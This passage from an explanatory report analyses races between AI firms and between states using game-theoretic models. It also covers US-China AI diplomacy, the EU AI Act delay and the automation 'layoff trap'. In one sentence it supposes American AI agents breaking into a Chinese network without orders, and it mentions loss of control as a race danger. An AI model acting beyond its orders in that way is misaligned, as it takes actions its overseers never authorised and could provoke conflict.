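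The firms stop somewhere between the bounds, depending on how much they value later profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times below it. The table shows some outcomes if the whole market earns 1 a year and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

| | First firm to stop expects | Other firm expects | Chance of disaster |
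| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Neither firm starts** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| **One never starts, the other stops at 1.6** | 1.7 | 7.2 | 12% |
| **They stop at 2.9 and 3.5** | 2.6 | 3.7 | 46% |
| **Both stop at 5** | 2.3 | 2.3 | 71% |

Stopping together at 5 is not an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by stopping first at about 2.9. The third row is an equilibrium, and it leaves the firms with 35% and 65% of the market. Both would be better off if neither had started, but a firm that expected its rival to stay at zero could raise its payoff from 5 to 7.2 by developing alone. So even perfect visibility only limits how far these firms go, and does not give them the outcome they both like best.

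The example is harsh because the market never grows, so progress only moves customers from one firm to the other. If each year of a firm's own development also raised its profits by 20%, the bounds would rise to 2.7 and 7. If the market still didn't grow but competition were fiercer, so that a one-year lead was worth as much as a two-year lead is in the example, the bounds would widen to 1.3 and 10.

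### Why each firm wants to stop second

Firms usually cannot tell right away that a rival has stopped. In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news is always true, but it does not include when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing does not know whether its rival is still developing or the news has yet to arrive.

To isolate the effect of the delay, Fudenberg and Koh start from a point where the danger is already so high that each firm would stop if it knew the other had. In their charts, taking the unit of time as a year, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's development lowers it at 25%. The disaster rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the firms discount the future at 10%. (These numbers break one condition that the example sets,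 that the discount rate exceed the 25-point gap between the two profit rates, but every value below is finite without it.)

If both firms stop at once and know it, each can expect 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each expects

1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18

A firm that stops while its rival races on forever expects 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74. If the rival instead stops when it discovers that the firm has stopped, the result depends on how long the discovery takes. The table compares stopping first with stopping second, where the firm keeps developing until it finds out that its rival has stopped.

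| Average time to detect a stop | Stopping first | Stopping second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **15 years** | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| **2 years** | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| **1 year** | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| **1 month** | 9.06 | 9.60 |

Stopping second is always better than stopping first, because a firm that is still developing takes customers from one that has stopped, so each firm hopes the other will stop first. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides would rather quit than fight forever but neither wants to quit first. The biologist John Maynard Smith modeled it in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals.

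When detection is fast, the contest is short. With a one-month detection delay, a firm gains about 0.5 times the annual profit by stopping second instead of first, but loses about 0.6 times the annual profit in a month when both firms keep developing. It therefore has no reason to hold out unless it expects its rival to concede within roughly a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if detection is fast enough, the expected distance the firms go past the upper bound is at most proportional to the delay.

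When detection takes 15 years on average, stopping first is worth 1.18, the same as racing forever. With a longer delay, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better by racing too, so the race can continue until a disaster happens, even though both firms would be much better off stopping together. They could still stop together if each were confident that the other would stop at the same moment, but they need not expect that.

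A threshold of 15 years seems easy to meet, since almost any inspection would be faster. It is so long because these firms are patient and face an extreme danger. The formula for the threshold is

(disaster rate − own gain + loss to rival) / (discount rate × own gain)

which here is (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15. With a discount rate of 50%, a disaster rate of 0.55 and a loss to the rival's progress of 10% a year, it falls to 0.6 years, or about seven months. A company that needs revenue soon to pay for computing power it has already ordered may behave like this impatient firm. The formula also implies that a more dangerous technology is easier to stop, because danger lowers the value of racing by more than it lowers the value of stopping first.

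### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

In both versions so far, each firm is certain that its rival will stop once it has good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might instead be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns.

Suppose detection takes two years on average and the two firms have agreed to stop today. A firm could secretly continue until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Checking first lowers the firm's payoff by 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 if the rival has kept its word, and raises it by 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 if the rival will never stop. Keeping the agreement is better if the firm believes there is at least an 8.7% chance that its rival has stopped, since 0.087 × 4.55 is about equal to 0.913 × 0.44.

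Without an agreed date, one firm has to stop alone and hope its rival follows. Compared with racing forever, the firm gains 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.06 if the rival stops once it finds out, and loses 0.44 if the rival never stops. The firm is therefore better off stopping if it is at least 17% confident that the rival will follow.

When trust is below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. Between 8.7% and 17%, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 17%, a certain race to disaster is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival never to stop on its own would do better by stopping first. Some risk remains, since each firm may hold out in the hope that the other will concede. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance that two reasonable firms race forever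 is at most the square of the ratio of the odds at the 17% threshold to the actual odds. This limit is 24% when trust is 30%, and 4% when trust is 50%.

Faster detection affects the two thresholds in opposite ways.

| Average time to detect a stop | Confidence needed to stop on an agreed date | Confidence needed to stop first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **4 years** | 7% | 30% |
| **2 years** | 9% | 17% |
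| **1 year** | 12% | 11% |
| **6 months** | 18% | 8% |
| **1 month** | 52% | 5% |

A firm that can quickly check whether its rival has stopped loses little by checking before it stops too, so an agreement to stop on a set date requires more trust. But quick detection also shortens the time that a firm stopping alone must wait for its rival to follow. If two firms are each 10% confident in the other and detection takes two or four years, they can stop together on an agreed date. If detection takes one year, they will not keep such an agreement and neither will stop first, so they race until disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An inspection system that cut the delay from two years to one would therefore make matters worse, while one that cut it to six months would lead the firms to stop.

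The percentages in the table are low because the disaster rate is high. If the rate were 0.6 a year (a 45% chance of disaster within a year) instead of 1, firms with a one-year detection delay would need to be about 25% confident in their rivals, rather than 11%, before a race stopped being certain. At the original rate, a firm less than about 5% confident in its rival will race even if detection is instant.

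### When the danger is uncertain and the firms differ

The rival that never stops may be acting rationally. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the disaster rate, but real developers disagree about it, and a company that thinks the danger is small has good reason to keep going. Suppose in the logit example that one firm believes the true disaster rate is 0.1 times the level of technology, while its rival believes it is half that. If the worried firm stops at 5, the rival goes on alone to about 5.9. If the worried firm is right, and no disaster has struck by the time it stops, those extra months carry a 38% chance of one. The worried firm can foresee this, so it can no longer count on ending the race by stopping. Zuckerberg argued in September that companies have enough reason to be careful without an agreement, and a competitor who believes he means it would expect to gain less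 by stopping first.

The model also represents a disaster only as a loss of profits. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep holding back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Executives who fear for their families as well as their shares may therefore stop sooner than the model predicts, provided their boards allow it.

Real races have more than two firms. If each can see the others, the argument about stopping at the upper bound still works with any number, because each firm that stops prompts the next to stop, until the last has nothing to gain by going on alone. But in a race among five equal firms, each lacks 80% of the market, so the upper bound in the logit example rises from 5 to 8, and the chance of disaster before reaching it rises from 71% to 96%. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on delay and trust to more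 than two firms. Trust probably becomes a bigger obstacle, since each firm has to be confident in every rival at once.

More developers may also mean more danger at any given level of technology, for instance if each runs its own risky experiments. An extension to *Racing to Ruin* covers this case and finds that the upper bound still depends only on the danger a single firm creates. If two firms each created a disaster rate of 0.1 times their level, the total rate at level 5 would be 100% a year instead of 50%, yet the bound would stay at 5. The last firm to stop considers only the danger it would cause on its own, and its rival cannot end the race without it.

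Assuming the firms are equal hides another obstacle. Suppose that in the logit example a leader at level 3 has 80% of the market and its rival is 1.4 years behind. The leader would gladly stop, since further development would raise its profit by 0.2 a year against a disaster rate of 0.3. The rival could raise its profit by 0.8 a year, and it would add nothing to the danger until it caught up, because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. An agreement for both to stop immediately would make the leader's advantage permanent, so the rival has reason to refuse it even if it fears a disaster just as much. The leader may not want to wait while the rival catches up. OpenAI had to accept a similar wait when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Meta was catching up.

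Finally, the model assumes that the danger disappears when development stops. If a dangerous system remains dangerous after that, stopping only prevents the danger from increasing. In the extreme case, where the danger is constant from the start regardless of what the firms build next, stopping makes a firm no safer, so it has no reason to stop.

### Pauses that a firm can end

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, and leaves restarts to later work. Of its assumptions, this one fits 2026 worst. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after it stopped in September, and Anthropic, which decided to delay part of its next training run, is also free to continue. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same economists finished five weeks later, lets firms change speed at any moment, so they can pause and resume. In its model, the world's ability to manage AI safely, which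 includes safety research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady rate slower than full-speed development. The firms are in danger only when the most advanced system exceeds that ability.

In this version, a pause gives safety time to catch up, rather than ending the danger from a system that is already too advanced. Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy they call pacing, in which the leader develops until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or the other firm catches up. A firm that is behind always develops at full speed. Once the two firms are level and have reached the limit of what the world can manage, they advance together at the pace of safety.

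Whether two rival firms prefer pacing, or developing only as fast as safety improves, to racing depends on how much profit growth they would give up. Suppose each firm's profit grows by 10% a year when both develop at full speed, and safety improves half as fast as full-speed development. Pacing then cuts their growth to 5% a year. If going beyond the safe level brings a constant disaster rate of more than 5% a year, both firms would do better by pacing forever than by racing forever.

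Firms that could sustain pacing may still race, because racing can be an equilibrium too unless the danger is high. Faster progress on safety widens the conditions under which pacing can last and narrows those under which racing can. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, so that pacing would barely slow them, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is low enough.

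If firms can restart development after stopping, one can break an agreement months after joining it, which is impossible when stopping is final. But its rival can respond by speeding up, and the prospect of a race in which both lose gives each firm a reason to hold back now. This threat deters a firm only if its rival would notice in time. Companies usually have stronger systems than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh examine a case where a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period. If safety advances at half speed and the period is six months, a firm that secretly develops at full speed will be three months ahead when its rival finds out. A longer period gives the firm a larger lead and a greater temptation to break the agreement.

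The length of a pause matters for the same reason. Suppose a rival needs a month on average to confirm that an announced pause is real, with the random delay that *Racing to Ruin* assumes. It would have only about a 31% chance of confirming the pause within 11 days, and about a 75% chance within six weeks. A pause of a week or two may give a company time to fix a fault in its own systems, but most rivals would still be unsure that the pause was real when it ended. Even a rival that was sure would have little reason to join a pause that will end on a fixed date whatever it does. It would have more reason to join if the first company promised to keep pausing for as long as others did.

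## Competition between states

When a company cannot tell whether a domestic rival has really paused, their government could inspect them both. But no government has authority over both the United States and China, whose companies train most of the strongest models. Each country also has military reasons to distrust the other and to hide its work. International relations scholars have long studied how such distrust pushes countries into contests that neither side wanted, a problem they call the security dilemma.

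### How protection comes to look like a threat

Suppose a country buys more tanks only to be safe. Its neighbor sees the tanks but doesn't know why they were bought, so it buys more too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that this security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when countries cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

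AI makes it hard to tell defense from attack. A model that finds faults in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into its neighbor's, and a large data center looks similar from outside whether it serves hospitals or is used to design weapons. Analysts disagree about whether AI will make attacking easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could help invent biological weapons or find the submarines a country relies on to answer a nuclear attack. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

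Competing companies face a milder version of this problem, because they can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and regulators can fine those that break the rules. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, so an agreement between states lasts only as long as each prefers to keep it.

States also have more to lose than companies. When a company goes bankrupt, its staff can look for other jobs, but a government may fear that a rival with much better AI could disarm it or dictate to it. In Armstrong's race model, this fear would count as very high enmity, because losing seems almost as bad as a disaster. Governments can also do things that no lawful company can, such as sabotaging or bombing a rival's data centers.

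States can also keep AI systems secret more easily than companies, which eventually have to show customers a product. An army can use a system without announcing it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead.

States have one advantage over companies in coordinating. Each government can bind the companies on its territory, so an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover nearly all the leading developers.

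### When two countries would hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a game between two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

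A country that accelerates alone raises the prize it can expect by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and also causes the loss *c*. If *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, so that *g* is 20.

| A country's expected payoff | Shared loss of 10 | Shared loss of 30 |
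| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both hold back** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates, its rival holds back** | 70 | 50 |
| **It holds back, its rival accelerates** | 30 | 10 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |

In both columns, a country prefers to accelerate if its rival does, because it will suffer the loss either way. Given these payoffs, it will hold back only if it is more than *g*/*c* confident that its rival will too. That threshold is two-thirds when the loss is 30 and 10% when the loss is 200. When the loss is 10, no amount of confidence is enough. The countries therefore need less trust in each other to hold back when both think acceleration is more dangerous.

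This depends on both countries seeing the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that they judge the risks and rewards the same way, and acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington thought the loss would be 30 and Beijing thought 10, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate too.

Governments can also revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose the shared loss is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each country earns 5 a round if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone earns 7. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, the payoffs imply that both can keep holding back as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the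 next round. Above 50%, the threat is too weak, because AGI will probably arrive before the punishment has reduced the other country's earnings much.

An agreement between two countries could therefore hold for years and then collapse when AGI seems close. As with companies, the threat also depends on detecting a breach in time, which is why Abraham and colleagues want ways to verify compliance.

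### Why a larger disaster might not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic and sees the United States and China speeding up. In the standard theory of irreversible investment, by contrast, an investor facing great uncertainty and a large possible loss does best to wait and learn more, and even rivals may delay. Tan's explanation for the acceleration is close to Dziuda's for companies that race at a loss, which is that staying out offers no protection from a shared disaster.

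In the model, the state that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. Tan lets the second state keep a share of the prize but expects that share to be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the expected payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a disaster, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is more than I, however large *D* is. For deployment to be worthwhile, πV must also cover the expected loss from a disaster. When the prize is large enough to meet the first condition but not the second, a state deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range of prizes the suicide region.

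Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe and deploying it costs 8.

| The prize must exceed | Disaster costs each state 100 | Disaster costs each state 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **For going first to beat going second** | 10 | 10 |
| **For deployment to pay for itself** | 35 | 60 |
| **For deployment to benefit the two states together** | 60 | 110 |

If the prize is worth 20 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the first state expects a payoff of −12 and the second −20. Both would get 0 if neither deployed. Doubling the size of the disaster widens the range of prizes for which the states deploy despite a negative expected payoff, without making either more reluctant to go first.

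Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. But this comparison assumes that the other side also refrains, while his AGI model assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. If a state instead thinks its rival might also wait, then with a prize of 20 and a loss of 100 from disaster, it does better by waiting when it is more than 40% confident that the rival will wait. With a loss of 200, it needs only 20% confidence, so a larger disaster does deter, as in the RAND game.

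Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet decided whether to race, while Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side treats the other's acceleration as given. The disagreement is then a factual one about what each government believes the other will do.

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and deploying costs 8. Letting the rival go first would add 10 to the state's expected loss, so it would deploy even if its system were otherwise worth nothing to it. Among states that think this way, those that fear a disaster most have the most reason to hurry. Some companies reason similarly when they say that a careful developer should try to win.

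Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could require a deposit from whoever deploys, and keep it if an independent body has not certified the system as safe. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a disaster to one state. Tan admits this is impossible in practice but thinks a smaller deposit would help. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example with a disaster costing 100, the second state would need about 42% of the prize. A national regulator could impose either rule on companies, but between states both rules would depend on a treaty that each side wants.

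Tan argues that better monitoring has mixed effects. A state that knows its rival is years away can be careful, but one that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants states to combine monitoring with a shared prize. He also expects that a smaller accident would not end the race, because the reward for coming first would remain.

The assumption that the loser gets almost nothing may be too strong. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and a country that adopts the technology a year late might still gain a great deal from it.

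### Whether there is a race

Those who say that states are racing point to the money at stake and to official statements. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy. They also list American export controls, investment restrictions and a July 2025 White House plan that stresses national leadership, and mention similar initiatives in China and the European Union. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation, along with Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

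Most of these statements are American, and much of the money is private. Heavy investment by Google and OpenAI shows that companies are competing with each other, and they would do so even if China had no AI industry.

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, by making governments feel insecure, discouraging cooperation and lending support to cutting corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", writing that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

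Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in a desperate race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in government support and light regulation.

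This evidence has limits, because a country with a secret program would also look calm in public, and a company that profits from a warning may still be right. Abraham and colleagues mention another possibility, that the United States is concentrating on building the most capable models and China on spreading them through its economy, in which case the two countries would be competing hard but for different things.

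In RAND's model, talk can start a race only if the countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. If China needs to be two-thirds confident that the United States will hold back, a president's speech that lowers its confidence from 70% to 60% would lead China to accelerate. Critics of race talk therefore have to show that both governments have these preferences.

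Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questions whether winning would be worth much. In one of her games, two players can each build powerful AI at a cost of 1. A lone builder takes everything the other owns, worth 10, but if either player builds, the AI may destroy what both of them own. If the chance of destruction is below 45%, each player does best to build whatever the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does best to copy the other. Above 90%, each does best not to build, even if the other does. The numbers are invented, but the game shows why a government that thinks disaster very likely should not want to win, and why calling the competition a race is not very informative until we know how large the danger is.

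In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on safety, then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that a US government in the lead would choose to use its advantage for safety. They think the current administration has shown little interest in doing so.

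### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race. The first is that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.

A race between states also raises the risk of war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state might automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because nobody can measure AI power well, each side might believe it would win a war. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make a clash more likely.

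Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war over AI is likely now. Most politicians treat superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They would worry more if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

The third danger is that people lose control of the AI, so that neither country wins. A race would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, draw money and researchers away from it, and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Officials might accept a serious risk of losing control because they thought falling behind would be worse.

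This danger could also help the two governments cooperate if both took it seriously. A country that cannot control its AGI gains little by developing it first, so the advantage of going first shrinks as the shared loss grows. In the RAND game, both changes reduce how much each country must trust the other before it holds back.

Rendall and colleagues recommend doing more safety research and giving the results away, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Under the RAND payoffs, if shared research cut the loss from 30 to 10, two racing countries would each expect 50 instead of 30. But the game would also change from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma, making an agreement to hold back harder to keep.

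### Competing through looser rules

Governments can also compete for AI developers by relaxing their rules. If one country does this, another may follow to keep its own developers, and both can end up with weaker rules than either wanted. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn that regulation would make the United States fall behind its competitors.

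The European Union's delay of parts of its AI Act is a useful test of whether this is happening. The Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

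When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and that some member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. It also presented the wider package as a way to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. Critics saw a retreat under pressure from Washington and large technology companies.

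The postponement alone does not show a race to the bottom, because missing standards would justify a delay even if Europe had no competitors. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A second postponement after the standards are ready, or a cut in the duties themselves, would be stronger evidence of a race.

The Act also limits what a company can gain by moving, because it covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. Competition between states puts less pressure on such rules than on rules about training, which a company could escape by building its models in another country.

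### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

At the second meeting, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to add a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing the agreement in nearly the same words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange in November.

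CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use it. The difference matters less than it seems, because Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the US and China, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

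If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation through an incident channel between the two governments could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not help either side find out whether the other has slowed its AI development, and neither has promised to slow down. It therefore reduces the danger of accidental war more than the pressure to race.

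Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. The rules require licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Washington can see the rules as protection because they limit what a rival's army might build, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. Its most likely response is to depend less on American technology and trust Washington less.

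The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

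In these weeks the US government did not act as the single player that the models assume. Bessent, who was preparing the dialogue, complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. Trump put off tougher limits and told reporters that he did not want to insult China just before his visit. He also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Chinese officials trying to judge whether the United States will hold back have to guess which of these positions will prevail.

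## What competition between employers does to workers

Governments and developers influence how fast AI improves, but most workers feel its effects through their employers, who decide which tasks to give to AI. Because employers also compete with each other, a firm may have higher costs than its rivals if they automate work that it still pays staff to do. If it automates too, it may gain less than it expected.

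### The layoff trap

A firm that replaces an employee with AI saves money. The employee loses income and buys less, so other firms lose sales, which is an externality of the layoff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that all foresee this loss of sales and automate anyway.

The firms in the model are identical and sell the same product. Workers spend part of their wages on it, and in the basic version owners spend nothing on it. The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so they also share any fall in it equally.

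Suppose a worker earns 60 and an AI system can do the job for 50. Replacing the worker saves the firm 10. The worker used to spend half the wage on the industry's product and finds no other income, so the industry loses 30 in sales. If five firms share the loss equally, each loses 6. The firm that replaced the worker gains 4, but its four rivals lose 24 between them, so the five firms together lose 20.

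Every firm faces the same choice and replaces a worker for the same reason. Each firm saves 10 but loses 30 in sales, 6 from its own layoff and 24 from its rivals' layoffs. That leaves each firm 20 worse off than if none had automated. A firm that alone kept its worker would lose 24 instead of 20, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

In the paper's formula, firms start to automate when their number exceeds the lost sales divided by the saving. Here that is 30/10 = 3, so firms would keep their workers if there were three of them but automate if there were four. The joint loss per task is lost sales minus saving, which is again 20. A monopolist would bear the whole 30 in lost sales and keep the worker, so in this model competition causes the job losses.

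In this example, the owners harm themselves by replacing workers only when AI costs between 30 and 54. If its cost fell from 50 to 20, the saving of 40 would exceed the lost sales of 30, so the firms would gain jointly from replacing people, though the workers would still lose. As AI gets cheaper, each firm's incentive to keep cutting jobs grows, as Tsoukalas says in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, but in this simple version the owners' joint loss shrinks.

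### How far firms go

The full model adds the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work, which rises with each task automated. Suppose AI costs 20, saving 40, and integration costs almost nothing for the easiest task and 100 for the hardest. With five firms, each automates 34% of its tasks. It stops when integrating the next task would cost 34, which is the saving of 40 minus the firm's own 6 in lost sales. If the firms decided together, they would count all 30 in lost sales and stop at 10%. The table compares each firm's profit with what it would earn if nobody automated.

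| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per original worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 10% | +0.5 |
| **2** | 25% | −0.6 |
| **5** | 34% | −2.4 |
| **10** | 37% | −3.1 |

Cheaper AI raises both the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would be best for them jointly, and the gap between the two stays the same. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because a firm that automates more than its rivals can then sell more and take customers from them. When every firm does this, each ends up with its old share of the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. They add that prices fall as output grows, but their measure leaves out what buyers gain from this, so the result does not mean that better AI makes people poorer overall.

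### Why most remedies fall short

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test how well several remedies close the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group. The table applies their formulas to the five firms in the second example, where AI costs 20.

| Remedy | Share that firms automate | Share that would suit them jointly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 34% | 10% |
| **Wages fall from 60 to 40 and stay there** | 16% | 0% |
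| **Basic income for everyone** | 34% | 10% |
| **Tax on all profits** | 34% | 10% |
| **Firms give all profits to workers** | 30% | 10% |
| **Retraining restores half of lost income** | 37% | 25% |
| **Four of the five firms agree on a limit** | 16% (the fifth, 34%) | 10% |
| **Tax of 24 per automated task** | 10% | 10% |

Lower wages reduce the saving from automation, which should slow automation. But they also reduce workers' spending, and each firm still bears only a fifth of the lost sales. Wages would have to fall to about 22, barely more than the cost of the AI, before the five firms stopped automating altogether.

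A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it does not change the incentive to automate. It may even make the problem worse, because higher profits attract new firms, and automation increases with the number of firms. This result applies only to payments that go to everybody. Wage insurance and other payments to people who have lost their jobs work more like retraining. A tax on all profits takes the same fraction whatever a firm decides, so it does not change which choice is most profitable.

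New competitors do not solve the problem either. In the first example, if a fourth firm entered, all four would replace all their workers. If entry is cheap, firms keep arriving and all of them automate. If entry is somewhat more expensive, the fourth firm may stay out because it foresees that profits would collapse. The jobs then survive, but only because the three existing firms face too little competition.

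Profit-sharing helps a little, since workers spend some of what they receive on the industry's product. But no firm would start it alone. Workers would spend half of the shared profit in the industry and the firm would get a fifth of that, so it would recover only 10% of what it gave away.

Retraining addresses the cause, because people who find new work keep spending. In the table, it raises automation from 34% to 37%, but it also raises the share that would be best for the firms as a group, and the gap between the two shrinks by half. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs than before, the gap would reverse and firms would automate too little, because each would receive only a fifth of the extra spending it created. Tsoukalas told HCAMag that five of the six policies the paper evaluates "fail", but the paper rates retraining and profit-sharing as partial remedies.

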